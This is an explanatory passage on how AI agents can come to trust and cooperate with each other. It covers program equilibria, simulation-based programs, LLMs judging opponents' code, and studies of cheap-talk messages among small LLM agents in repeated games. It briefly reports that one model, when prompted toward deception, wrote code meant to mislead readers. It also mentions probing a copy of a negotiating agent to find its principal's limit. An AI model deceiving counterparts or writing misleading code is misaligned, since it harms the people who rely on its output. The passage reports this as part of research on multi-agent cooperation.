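In theory, agents could also trust each other by inspecting each other's programs, an idea the economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed in 2004. Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that can read the other's code, and both submit one that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate. If either player changes its program to defect, the other program defects too, so neither gains by changing. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium and proved that such programs can sustain any achievable result that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own.

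The example is fragile, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If two people write slightly different versions of the program, the versions will defect against each other. A program could instead look for a proof that the other will cooperate, but finding one may be impossible if the other is a large neural network.

Simulation avoids the need for a proof. One program that uses it cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program and cooperates only if that program does. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other until one cooperates outright, and every program earlier in the chain of simulations then cooperates too. With ε at 10 percent, the chain averages nine simulations. With three or more players, the number of simulations can grow uncontrollably, but Cooper and colleagues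 show that giving every program the same random numbers prevents this.

Language models can read short programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would always cooperate with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. They also had Kimi-K2 write programs for repeated games. When its instructions encouraged deception, it sometimes wrote code designed to mislead the reader. In simulated competition over many generations, both cooperative and deceptive programs could survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but neither survived in a more complex coin-collecting game.

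Applying this to a negotiating agent is much harder. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a short program, and often on randomness. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's strategy, which gives only an estimate. The other side could instead run a copy of the agent, but it would need the agent's private instructions and proof that the copy matches the agent it will face. It could also try thousands of offers on the copy to find the principal's limit. More realistically, two companies could share a short program that only releases payments, and keep their negotiating agents private.

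### Messages that nobody enforces

Cheap talk, meaning messages that nobody enforces, can still be useful. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other two-player games for ten rounds. In half of the 19,200 pairings, both agents sent a one-sentence message before each choice.

Agents changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. When messages were allowed, both agents also chose the cooperative option more often, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game, and their average payoffs rose. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting tested, and less steady in five, all with the game framed as a social or team situation.

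Much of the average effect comes from reducing how often Qwen and Granite switched. Without messages, both switched in more than 90 percent of rounds, usually alternating between the two options whatever the game rewarded. Messages lowered their switching rates by 83 and 74 percentage points, but those of Gemma and Falcon by only 15 and 8. When the researchers replayed Qwen's games with unrelated text in place of the partner's message, the text still had more than half of the message's immediate steadying effect, so the content of the messages was not the only cause.

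Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents repeated their choices, not whether they kept their promises. All four models they tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a larger model might gain less from messages or use them to mislead. A message such as "I'll ship on Monday" can help two agents coordinate if both want the deal to succeed. If the seller would gain by not shipping, the buyer still needs a deposit from the seller or a real chance of catching a breach.
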